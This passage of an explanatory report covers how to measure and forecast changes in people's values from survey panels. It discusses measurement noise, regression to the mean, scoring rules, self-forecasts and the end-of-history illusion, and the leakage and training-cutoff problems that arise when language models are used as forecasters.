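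Change can still be measured. If the true scores had correlated at only 0.5, the reliability of the change score would be 0.67, because there would be much more real change to detect. Average change can also be measured far more precisely than one person's change. In the example, the average change of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.02 SD, because their errors mostly cancel. If everyone's values rose by the same amount, the change score would have a reliability of zero because nobody changed more than anybody else, but the survey would still measure the rise very well.

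### Regression to the mean

With the same numbers, suppose Hanna's stimulation score in 2008 was one standard deviation (SD) above the average. If we know nothing else about her, our best guess for her next score is 0.72 SD above the average, a fall of 0.28 SD.

Most of that expected fall comes from measurement error rather than a change in her values. People who score high are more likely than others to have had an upward error that day. On average, the true position of people with her score is 0.8 SD above the mean, so 0.20 SD of the fall occurs because the first error doesn't repeat. The other 0.08 SD is real change, because true scores correlate at 0.9 over time and high ones therefore tend to move slightly towards the average. Both parts are regression to the mean, which doesn't make the population more alike, because errors and real changes also move other people out from the middle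 to replace those who moved in.

A forecaster can exploit this without understanding the people involved. In this example, predicting that high scorers will fall and low scorers will rise gives a correlation of 0.37 with the recorded changes. The same forecast would correlate at 0.32 even if nobody's values had changed and all the recorded changes were noise.

The limit of 0.53 holds only for predictors that are unrelated to the errors. Hanna's first answer contains an error, so a forecaster who has that answer can predict some of the recorded change by expecting the error to disappear. A forecaster who had the first answers and also knew all the true scores could reach a correlation of 0.80. A high correlation with recorded change is therefore weak evidence of insight into values, unless the forecast also beats a baseline that moves every score towards the average.

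### Unstable moral choices

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how unstable answers affect AI models trained on people's moral choices. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, life years gained from a transplant, child dependants, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart.

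Every session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time. On average, people reversed their choice on a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Reversals were rarer when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when different features favoured different patients.

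The study uses two measures of stability. Response stability is the share of times a person gave their own most common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A in eight of them scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. Model stability concerns the rule behind the choices. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

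$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

If two sessions' models agree on 85 percent of comparisons and chance would give 50 percent, model stability is 0.7.

Splitting people at the median on each measure gave 147 who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both and about 50 in each mixed group. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse than the single-person networks in all four groups.

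Much of this gap would appear even if nobody's values had changed, because random answers are hard to predict. Noise also lowers measured model stability. A model fitted to 60 erratic choices will differ from the next session's model even if the person applies the same rule in both sessions, which may partly explain why the two measures correlate at 0.65.

Timing gives better evidence of drift. Agreement between models fell slightly as the gap between their training sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), whereas constant noise would make models from neighbouring sessions differ as much as models from distant ones. For doubly unstable participants, prediction errors also rose with the number of choices since training, clearly for three of the four training sessions. Something changed over those days, although it could have been people's patience with the study rather than their values.

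### Reflection or fatigue?

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those that come from tiredness. In their own data, people with stable responses tended to simplify over time and put more weight on the feature that already mattered most to them. This change is hard to classify as legitimate or arbitrary.

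In the first session, Tom, an invented participant, decides who should get a kidney by weighing life years gained, dependants, waiting time and criminal record. By the fifth, he considers only life years gained. After 200 dilemmas, he may have concluded that the other features shouldn't affect the decision, or he may be tired of the task. Both explanations predict the same choices. Faster answers don't distinguish them either, because a considered rule that uses one feature is also quick to apply.

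Retesting Tom after a long break would help. If he was tired, waiting time and dependants should start to matter again once he has rested. Asking him what influenced his choices would also help. The participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with stable responses named more features than their choices showed them using. This suggests fatigue, since they apparently still thought the neglected features mattered. But people are often wrong about how they decide, and the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

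Tom could also have started using the simple rule because he was tired, then looked back at his choices and decided it was right. Rejecting the change because fatigue is an arbitrary cause would discard a view he now holds, but relying only on his endorsement would mean accepting whatever view fatigue left him with. Which changes deserve weight is partly an ethical question that better measurement won't answer.

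### Spurious change in simulated panels

Researchers also simulate survey respondents by giving a language model a persona, such as a 45-year-old Republican with a college degree. Asking the persona the same question twice produces a simulated panel in which no time has passed, so any change in the answer is spurious.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared such panels with Americans who answered the same political questions twice, ten days apart. The Americans' answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases, and a few of these people had presumably changed their minds. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the answers of personas built and adjusted by existing methods crossed it in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases.

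The excess arises because the researchers take the probability the model gives each option and draw a new answer from those probabilities each time. A persona with a 90 percent chance of landing on one side and a 10 percent chance of landing on the other will switch in 18 percent of pairs. Common methods meant to make personas differ from one another, such as raising the randomness setting, spread the probabilities further and so make each persona less consistent.

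Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona fixed individual traits, including value priorities and issues on which it disagrees with its party, and then concentrated the probabilities on the most likely answers. This reduced switching on Qwen to 7.4 percent. The same settings on another open model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gave 0.4 percent, and nearly every other kind of persona on Gemma also switched less than real people. The closed model GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as consistent as the human respondents whichever persona it used. Jenke and King likewise found that 1,500 respondents simulated by Claude gave far more stable answers than the people they imitated.

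A simulated panel can show twice as much change as a real one or almost none, depending on the model and the settings. Tuning the randomness until the rate matches the human 8.1 percent would correct the total rate of change, but the switches would still be random and unrelated to which people actually change their minds.

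## How to test a forecast against panel data

To test a forecast of how a person's values change, a researcher needs two answers from that person to the same question, given years apart, and a way to hide the later one from the forecaster. Panel data provides both answers. Choosing a baseline for the forecast to beat is harder, because predicting no change already scores well.

### The protocol

1. Choose the panel, the questions, the people and the gap $k$ between the two waves.
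2. Freeze the record at wave $t$, keeping only what people had told the survey by then.
3. Fit the model and its rivals on earlier waves, for instance by learning from changes between 2012 and 2016 in order to forecast changes between 2016 and 2020.
4. Register the forecasts by depositing the numbers themselves in a dated public archive, with the code, the model version and the scoring rule.
5. Wait for wave $t+k$.
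6. Score every registered forecast, and report how many people gave no later answer.

Instead of waiting for a new wave, many researchers withhold one that has already been collected and forecast it. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this with the Dutch LISS panel. They gave language models people's answers from before 2023 and asked them to predict the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. In one task, the models used answers to one-off questionnaires to predict answers to the core questions that LISS repeats. The other task did the reverse.

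In both tasks, the models were not given the person's earlier answer to the question whose later answer they had to predict. The design therefore tests whether a model can predict a later answer from a partial record, but not whether it can predict change. The baseline was a language model with no information about the person, which is much weaker than using the person's previous answer as the baseline.

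In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulate how households revise their views of the economy. They preregistered a survey that questioned 1,034 Americans three times between September and November 2026. Preregistration stops a researcher from trying twenty prompts and reporting only the best result. But three months is a short time to look for changes in values.

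### Simple rivals

A better rival than no change allows for regression to the mean:

$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = m + b\,(y_t - m)$$

Here $m$ is the group's average and $b$ is the share of a person's distance from it that usually remains after $k$ years. If answers are equally spread out at both waves, $b$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. A third rival forecast adds the average change for people of that age and generation.

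The table applies these rivals to Hanna's stimulation score, which was 4.5 at age 30 and 3.0 at age 42. The group average of 3.6 is an assumption, but the correlation of 0.44 and the average fall of about a quarter of a point come from Leijen and colleagues' Dutch results.

| Rival | Forecast for age 42 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Drift towards the mean | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Drift plus age trend | 3.75 | 0.75 |

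Hanna's score happened to fall, as the last two rival forecasts predicted. For a woman whose score rose from 4.5, a forecast of no change would have been closest. Nobody could have made the last two forecasts in 2008, because they use Dutch figures from 2008 to 2020, the period being forecast.

The strongest statistical baseline is a regression trained on earlier waves. It can use a person's last answer, older answers, answers to related questions, age, education and anything else on file, and it uses other people's past changes to estimate how much weight to give each. The simpler baselines are special cases of it. If a language model can't predict better than this regression, what it learned from text adds nothing useful to the panel's data.

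### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose 1,000 people answer an agree-or-disagree question twice, and 780 of them give the same answer both times.

| Forecast | Right about those who repeated | Right about those who changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 780 of 780 | 0 of 220 | 78% |
| Model | 700 of 780 | 60 of 220 | 76% |

The model predicts a change for 140 people. It correctly predicts the new answers of 60 of them, and the other 80 did not change. Picking 140 people at random would have found only about 31 who changed, so the model seems to have learned something, yet it scores lower than a forecast that predicts no change for anyone.

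This is because only 43 percent of the people it picked changed. The best single guess for each of them is therefore their old answer, even though they are twice as likely to change as the average person. Accuracy scores only that guess, so it doesn't reflect their higher chance of changing.

The two-point gap isn't reliable. The two forecasts differ for 140 people, and the no-change forecast is correct for 20 more of them than the model is. The standard error of that difference is about 12 people, so another sample could reverse the order.

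### Scores that measure change

A skill score compares a forecast's error with that of the no-change baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of no change}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches persistence scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The model above makes 240 errors and persistence makes 220, so the model's skill is −0.09. For answers on a scale, researchers often use average squared error, which lets a forecaster express a modest expectation of change by predicting half a step.

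Forecasts stated as probabilities can be compared with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a change, 0 for none), so lower is better. Suppose the model gives the 140 people it predicts will change a 43 percent chance of changing and everyone else 19 percent, and those shares of each group do change. Its Brier score is 0.165. A persistence forecast, which gives everyone a zero chance of changing, scores 0.220, while a forecast that gives everyone a 22 percent chance scores 0.172. Most of the model's advantage over persistence, 0.048 of 0.055, can therefore be gained by giving everyone the same 22 percent chance instead of predicting no change with certainty.

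Even the small remaining advantage may come only from the model having learned that minority answers are less likely to last, rather than from insight into people. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people disagreed at first, and 110 moved in each direction. Then 44 percent of those who disagreed changed their answer, compared with 15 percent of those who agreed. Picking 140 of the 250 at random would find about 62 people who changed, slightly more than the model's 60. Predicting each person's chance of changing from the rate for their starting answer would lower the Brier score to 0.155.

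The test for this is to correlate predicted change with actual change while holding the starting answer fixed. For a yes-or-no question, that means scoring people who agreed and people who disagreed separately. For a scale, the usual formula is the partial correlation:

$$r_{F\Delta\cdot y} = \frac{r_{F\Delta} - r_{Fy}\,r_{\Delta y}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Fy}^2)(1-r_{\Delta y}^2)}}$$

$F$ is the predicted change, $\Delta$ the recorded change and $y$ the starting answer. In the earlier example of a scale with a reliability of 0.8, $y$ correlated at −0.37 with $\Delta$. If $F$ correlates at 0.37 with $\Delta$ but at −0.8 with $y$, the partial correlation between $F$ and $\Delta$, controlling for $y$, is only about 0.13. Noise keeps this partial correlation well below 1 even for excellent forecasts.

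Scoring forecasts on levels instead of changes can hide nearly all the difference between them. For the US consumer confidence index, Lin and colleagues report that a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous month's value, has a correlation of 0.967 with the monthly level, compared with 0.975 for their simulation. The simulation's correlation with month-to-month changes is 0.48.

Some forecasters give a range instead of a single number. An 80 percent interval should contain the later answer for 80 percent of people, and testers call the share it actually contains its coverage. Where 78 percent of people repeat their answer, a range containing only the old answer almost meets that standard, and a range covering the whole scale always contains the later answer. A proper score for 80 percent intervals therefore adds the interval's width to ten times any distance between the interval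 and the answer. Hanna's stimulation score at 42 is 3, so an interval of 2.5 to 4.5 gets 2, while an interval of 4 to 5 gets 11.

Testers should also check coverage by age and starting answer, both of which the forecaster knew. They shouldn't expect 80 percent coverage among people who turned out to have changed, because even well-calibrated intervals miss those people's answers more often.

### People's forecasts of themselves

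Another forecast to compare against is the one Hanna could have made of her own answers. In 2008 she knew things that no survey had recorded, such as whether she hoped to have a child.

In *The End of History Illusion*, the best-known research on such forecasts, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) concluded that people expect too little change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some, chosen at random, then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest answered as they expected to ten years later.

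The team compared people looking ahead with people ten years older looking back, so that both described the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than their elders remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained after 50. Studies of personality (7,519 people) and of preferences such as favourite music (7,130 people) found the same pattern. In a small experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

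Medical Xpress (2013) reported that most respondents came from the website of a French television show and that only about 20 percent were men. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that nobody had followed the same people over time, so the older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. He also doubted the concert comparison, because people know how their old favourite's later albums turned out.

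Quoidbach and his co-authors tried to rule out faulty memory with data on 3,808 Americans from MIDUS, a long-running survey of midlife. These people took a personality test twice, about ten years apart, and the agreement between their two results was 0.52, where 1 means identical. In the team's own sample, agreement between current and remembered personality was almost the same, at 0.51, while agreement between current and predicted personality was 0.65. But the two samples took different tests, and the change measured in MIDUS also includes noise from testing people on two separate occasions.

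The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more basic flaw, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone who scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion expects to move by 15 points but has no idea in which direction. Her best forecast is 50, which looks as if she expects to stay the same. In symbols, where $E$ is the average over everything that might happen to her,

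$$|E(y_{t+k}) - y_t| \;\le\; E\,|y_{t+k} - y_t|.$$

The study measured the left side for people looking ahead and the right side for people looking back. The left side is smaller whenever a person might move either way, so a gap would appear even if everyone's expectations were correct. The preference study has the same problem. If each of five preferences has a 40 percent chance of changing, the best prediction for each is "the same", even though two will change on average.

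The team had partly anticipated the problem of direction by asking another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Again, people predicted less change than they remembered. This question avoids the problem unless people answered it by picturing one likely future self. According to the 2013 explanation of Ellenberg's point, readers of his blog reanalysed some of the raw data and found that the illusion largely disappeared.

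Later studies followed the same people over time. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) had 155 American students rate their values and personality and predict the answers they would give a year later. A second study followed 203 graduating students for four months and added a knowledge quiz. Across all measures, people changed 0.72 SD more than they had predicted and 0.51 SD more than they later remembered, though both gaps are partly noise.

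The students' predictions also erred toward improvement. Those whose average trait rating fell, by 12.3 points out of 100, had predicted a rise of 3.6, while those whose rating rose, by 13.1 points, had predicted a rise of 7.7. The students seem to have known something about how they would change, but people who start low may both expect to improve and drift upwards anyway, so a tester would need to control for starting scores.

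The longest test concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a value. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of MIDUS, about nine years apart. At the middle wave, 2,390 people rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Of these, 36 percent expected too little change, 38 percent got the amount right and 26 percent expected too much.

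In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that ratings in the same panel moved, on average, 0.15 of a point more than people had predicted. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) reproduced that result but found that people in their thirties to fifties had expected too much improvement, and people over 70 too much decline. These findings are compatible because people underestimated how far their ratings would move and were often wrong about the direction.

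The correlations in Harris and Busseri's paper allow a more direct test. Satisfaction at the last wave correlated at 0.52 with people's rating nine years earlier, but at only 0.36 with their own forecast. Even their rating from about 18 years earlier correlated more strongly than the forecast, at 0.45. The published averages and spreads imply a mean squared error of about 2.1 for predicting no change and 3.3 for the forecasts, which gives the forecasts a skill score of −0.55. Controlling for satisfaction at the time of the forecast, the forecasts correlate with the outcome at 0.07.

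Economists call a similar error projection bias. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. In a simple version of their model, a predicted taste is a weighted average of the current taste and the true future taste. If the weights are equal, people predict half of the change, and a tester could correct their forecasts by doubling the predicted change.

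In the MIDUS data, that correction would make forecasts worse. Multiplying people's predicted changes by about 0.2 minimises squared error, even though people underestimated how much they would change. A tester can still include people's own forecasts in a regression and use earlier waves to estimate their weight. Asking someone else for a forecast may also help. *Forever young* (2024) found the end-of-history pattern in children aged 4 to 11 when they answered about themselves, but not when they answered about other people.

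### What can spoil the test

Information about the outcome can leak into a frozen record through ordinary data processing. Survey organisations may use later waves to fill gaps in earlier ones, and researchers may pick questions because they already know that the answers changed. Wave numbers also don't reliably show when people were interviewed. Understanding Society, a British household panel, takes two years to complete each wave, so some people answer one wave before others have answered the previous one. The remedy is to freeze the record by interview date and use only files released before the later interviews began. But archives don't always keep old releases, and these steps don't remove what a language model has already read, which the next section discusses.

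Testers can't see the outcomes for people who drop out of a panel. Suppose a tester registers forecasts for 1,000 people and 700 of them answer again, 546 with the same answer as before. A forecast of no change is right for 78 percent of those who stayed. Its accuracy for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 55 percent, if everyone who left had changed, to 85 percent, if none of them had. Weighting can narrow the range, but only if the answers are missing at random. Testers can also report the score under several assumptions. If a third of the leavers had changed, accuracy would be about 75 percent. Selecting people with complete records makes the problem worse. Jia and colleagues sampled 500 people for each task and, within each demographic group, favoured those who had answered the most questions.

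A new wording or interview method can look like a change of mind. The General Social Survey relied on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, then added web and telephone answers, and people may be franker about sex or drugs on a website than with an interviewer in the room. The best remedy is to give a random half of the panel the old version at the later wave. The difference between the halves shows how much the new version changes the average answer, but not how much it changes Hanna's, since she may react more strongly than most.

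The words can also stay the same while their meaning shifts. In 2008, "secure surroundings" might have made Hanna think of burglars, and in 2020 of a virus. Researchers check for this by testing whether the items on a scale relate to one another, and to the total, in the same way at both waves. If one item has shifted and the others haven't, they can drop it. The test can't detect a shift that affects every item alike, and researchers can't use it for a value measured by only one item, such as stimulation in the Dutch panel. Interviews that ask people what they had in mind can help, if researchers did them at both waves.

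Repeated interviewing may change people's answers. A question about tradition could prompt someone to think about it for the first time, while an experienced respondent may learn which answers lead to extra questions. Many panels periodically recruit newcomers, and testers can compare them with long-standing members of the same age and background. But the long-standing members are also the ones who chose to stay, so the comparison mixes the effects of interviewing and drop-out. Asking people to forecast their own values adds another risk, since they may remember the forecast and try to match it. Asking only a random half of the panel for forecasts would show whether forecasting changes later answers.

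### Which panels could serve

No panel combines a full set of value questions, yearly waves, a long history and quick release.

| Panel | Relevant questions | Interviews | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISS (Netherlands) | Rokeach's values, Big Five, politics, religion | Since 2007; most core topics yearly | Through the year, topic by topic |
| Socio-Economic Panel, or SOEP (Germany) | Importance of life goals, Big Five | Yearly since 1984; these questions every few years | Yearly, after a long delay |
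| Understanding Society (UK) | Political, environmental and gender-role attitudes; Big Five in 2011–13 | Yearly since 2009; topics rotate | Yearly |
| HILDA (Australia) | Big Five, attitudes to family and work | Yearly since 2001; Big Five every four years | Yearly, about a year after the interviews |
| New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study | Short scales of values, traits and many attitudes | Yearly since 2009 | Yearly, to researchers who apply |
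| General Social Survey panels (US) | Social and political attitudes, trust | Mostly three interviews over four years, from 2006 | No regular new waves |
| American National Election Studies (ANES) panels | Policy views, equality, moral traditionalism | Around elections; one panel covers 2016, 2020 and 2024 | After an election, if the panel continues |

The New Zealand study suits a registered forecast best because it measures values every year. LISS offers richer partial records because its members also answer one-off questionnaires on many other subjects. The German panel has the longest history for training a regression on slow change. In Wright and colleagues' analysis, people with personality data had taken part in an average of about 8 waves in LISS, 11 in the German panel and 14 in HILDA.

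The American panels are useful for attitudes, but the General Social Survey panels are better for a practice test than for a registered one. Their results have been public for years, so a recent language model may well have been trained on text about them.

A researcher who registers a twelve-year forecast at the end of 2026 cannot score it until 2038. A one-year forecast can be scored much sooner, but noise will account for most of the change recorded in a year. It makes sense to register forecasts for one, four, eight and twelve years from the same frozen record, so that the early scores can expose mistakes in the procedure and the later ones can test whether the model forecasts lasting change.

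## How language models handle time

Ending Hanna's record in 2008 doesn't remove information about later years from a language model's training data. A model with an old training cutoff has the opposite problem, because people will ask it about years its training data doesn't cover. Researchers call the ability to handle text and questions from after the cutoff temporal generalization.

### After the cutoff

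In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models perform on text written after their training data ends. They trained pairs of models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair got only articles from before 2018, while the other also got some from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted unseen articles from those two years, word by word. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, was 6 to 16 percent higher for the models without recent text, depending on the collection of articles. The gap grew as the articles got later.

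The models predicted new vocabulary especially poorly. In one news collection, words that had been rare or absent before the cutoff had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 for all words. The models also did poorly on terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which stand for changes in public attitudes. Making the models bigger didn't solve the problem, but continuing to train one on new articles as they appeared lowered the perplexity of the new words from 110 to 66.

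A time gap between training and test data hurts a language model's performance far more on some tasks than on others. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, trained GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another. They scored most tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A five-year gap lowered the score by 40 points when the task was to tell a US politician's party from a tweet, but by only 1 point when it was to guess the star rating of a restaurant review. Extra training on unlabelled text from the target period helped much less than labelled examples from that period. If the same holds for values, a few hundred fresh survey answers may help a forecaster more than a newer model.

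By 2024, researchers were also asking what date a model really represents. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that a model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one. Newer models still go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a benchmark where performance fell over four years by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice ones. Letting the models look up documents reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

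### Knowing, answering and projecting

Forecasting values requires several abilities that are easy to confuse. An example is a model with a 2026 training cutoff predicting a person's answer to the item about living in secure surroundings.

- **Knowing what was true at a date:** how important did Dutch people say this was in 2008, on average?
- **Answering as people did at that date:** what would a 30-year-old Dutch woman have ticked in 2008?
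- **Projecting past the cutoff:** what will Dutch women of 42 tick in 2032?

A model could give the correct average for 2008 but still produce answers typical of 2026 when prompted to play a woman from 2008. Neither recalling averages nor playing someone from the past guarantees a good projection of how a person's values change.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) gives cases in which language models answered correctly but attached the wrong month or year. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the best recent models scored over 90 percent on knowledge questions and on filling gaps in passages, but the top score was 71.7 percent when they had to write a passage that might have appeared in a given historical setting. These tests cover knowledge and prose, so they don't show whether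 a model that writes like an author of 1890 also ranks obedience and pleasure as people did then.

### Why values are harder than facts

Training text contains child-rearing advice from different periods. Unlike election results, this advice often has no date attached, and a web page from 2020 may repeat advice from 1960. When asked how important tradition is, a model may combine views from several decades into an answer that no generation held.

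The people who wrote the text are also an unrepresentative sample. In Luo and colleagues' collection of English from 1700 to 1913, 97.7 percent of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's libraries, mostly American publications. A model of "1913 values" built from it mainly reflects published authors whose books a rich university kept. Survey researchers can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting responses by traits such as age and education, but for most text nobody knows these traits of the writer.

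A change in the mix of writers can look like value drift where there was none. In Luu and colleagues' dataset of politicians' tweets, those by Republicans outnumbered those by Democrats by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. The team had left out everyone who changed party, so the shift came entirely from who was tweeting and how much.

Developers then train chat models further on answers that people or other models have rated highly. This rewards one good answer, whereas a population gives a range of answers, including rude, odd and unpopular ones. It can also bring present-day tastes into a model of the past. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931 and then tuned with a modern Claude model as the judge. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this tuning. Present-day opinions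 could enter the same way and would be harder to notice than a change in format.

### Forecasting a year the model has read about

A model with a 2026 cutoff that has to "forecast" Hanna's 2020 answers was almost certainly not trained on her questionnaire, but it was trained on text about the pandemic that began in 2020. It may therefore raise its forecast for secure surroundings, which did go from 3 to 5. The model would then appear to be good at forecasting Hanna's answers, when it had only relied on information about the pandemic. Economists call this lookahead bias, which is a form of leakage.

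Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, 201 settled before any of the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 should have made them equally poor at both sets, but it removed only 48 percent of the gap. It removed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so many texts repeat the outcomes. The instruction would probably also work poorly for well-publicised changes in attitudes, such as growing acceptance of same-sex marriage.

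The later questions might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, did worse at 0.204, a gap that is hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions. Yet GPT-5.1 was slightly the better of the two on questions that neither could have read about.

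Reading the model's reasoning doesn't expose the leak either. When reasoning models were given the instruction, 98.8 percent of their written reasoning didn't mention later events, yet their remaining gap in Brier score (0.097) was larger than that of other models (0.067). *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevents more leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", though both set the same limit.

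### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve such models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has a much earlier cutoff of 1913.

The model's makers began with about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of old English-language text. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes that would have carried traces of the present into the scanned books. To teach the model to answer questions, they needed example answers free of the modern language that people or models would use today. They built each answer from a passage published before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The separation isn't complete, because they used modern software to help write the questions and pick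 the examples.

To check the cutoff, the team measured how low a probability the model assigned to descriptions of events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. The descriptions became less probable around 1913. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data presumably covered all of the events, the probability stayed roughly flat. The team also asked the model directly about 1,744 events. The version with the most question-and-answer training gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6.2 percent of the events before the cutoff (about 36 of 576) and for 1 of the 1,168 events after it.

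The second figure is only partly reassuring, because a model that recalls so little of what it has read may also have absorbed later facts that it fails to recall. Some later facts did get in. Luo and colleagues traced the model's statements about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals that the library had catalogued under the year they began. They add that later social values may have leaked in too and are difficult to detect. Values are harder to check than facts, which can be dated, because nobody can say exactly which opinions a model from 1913 ought to lack.

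TypewriterLM also can't be used for a panel test, because no value panel existed in 1913. The 2013 version of DatedGPT could forecast answers from the later waves of the Dutch panel, but it is tiny, at 1.3 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the results of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If a small model of this kind fails to predict value drift, a larger one might still succeed.

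### Later outcomes and tests of recall

A tester using the strongest models has to wait for outcomes that nobody knew when developers trained them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as the boundary, because the model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. This works only if nobody updates the model or its built-in instructions after release. The tester must also keep the model off the web, or at least away from pages published after the forecast date.

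Testers can also ask a model for the outcome while withholding the evidence needed to predict it. In finance, they give only a company's name and a date and see whether the model answers anything other than "unknown". For values, they could ask for the Dutch average on security in 2020 without supplying the 2008 data. A correct answer would suggest that the model remembers the outcome, but wouldn't show how much that memory helps its forecasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested models that read central-bank documents as one input to an economic forecast. The test detected memory of the period, but that memory didn't measurably improve accuracy. Li and colleagues found the reverse in models whose reasoning showed no sign of memory but whose forecasts still benefited from it. Testers therefore need to check both whether a model remembers the period and whether memory improves its forecasts.

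### How good are models at forecasting in general?

The best AI systems now roughly match skilled people at forecasting events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

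Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price, so copying it would have been a good strategy.

Metaculus compares professional forecasters and bots more directly by giving both the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 individual ranking, professionals still took the top four places.

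This skill may not extend to slow changes in values. ForecastBench can only score questions that have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that those resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. The systems also depend heavily on current news, which doesn't cover changes like Hanna's declining interest in adventure. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing web search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

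Past forecasts are little help in judging how quickly the skill fades over longer periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, rarely came with probabilities and mostly lacked a baseline for comparison. Forecasting values also involves many conditional questions, such as how Hanna would change if she had a child. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

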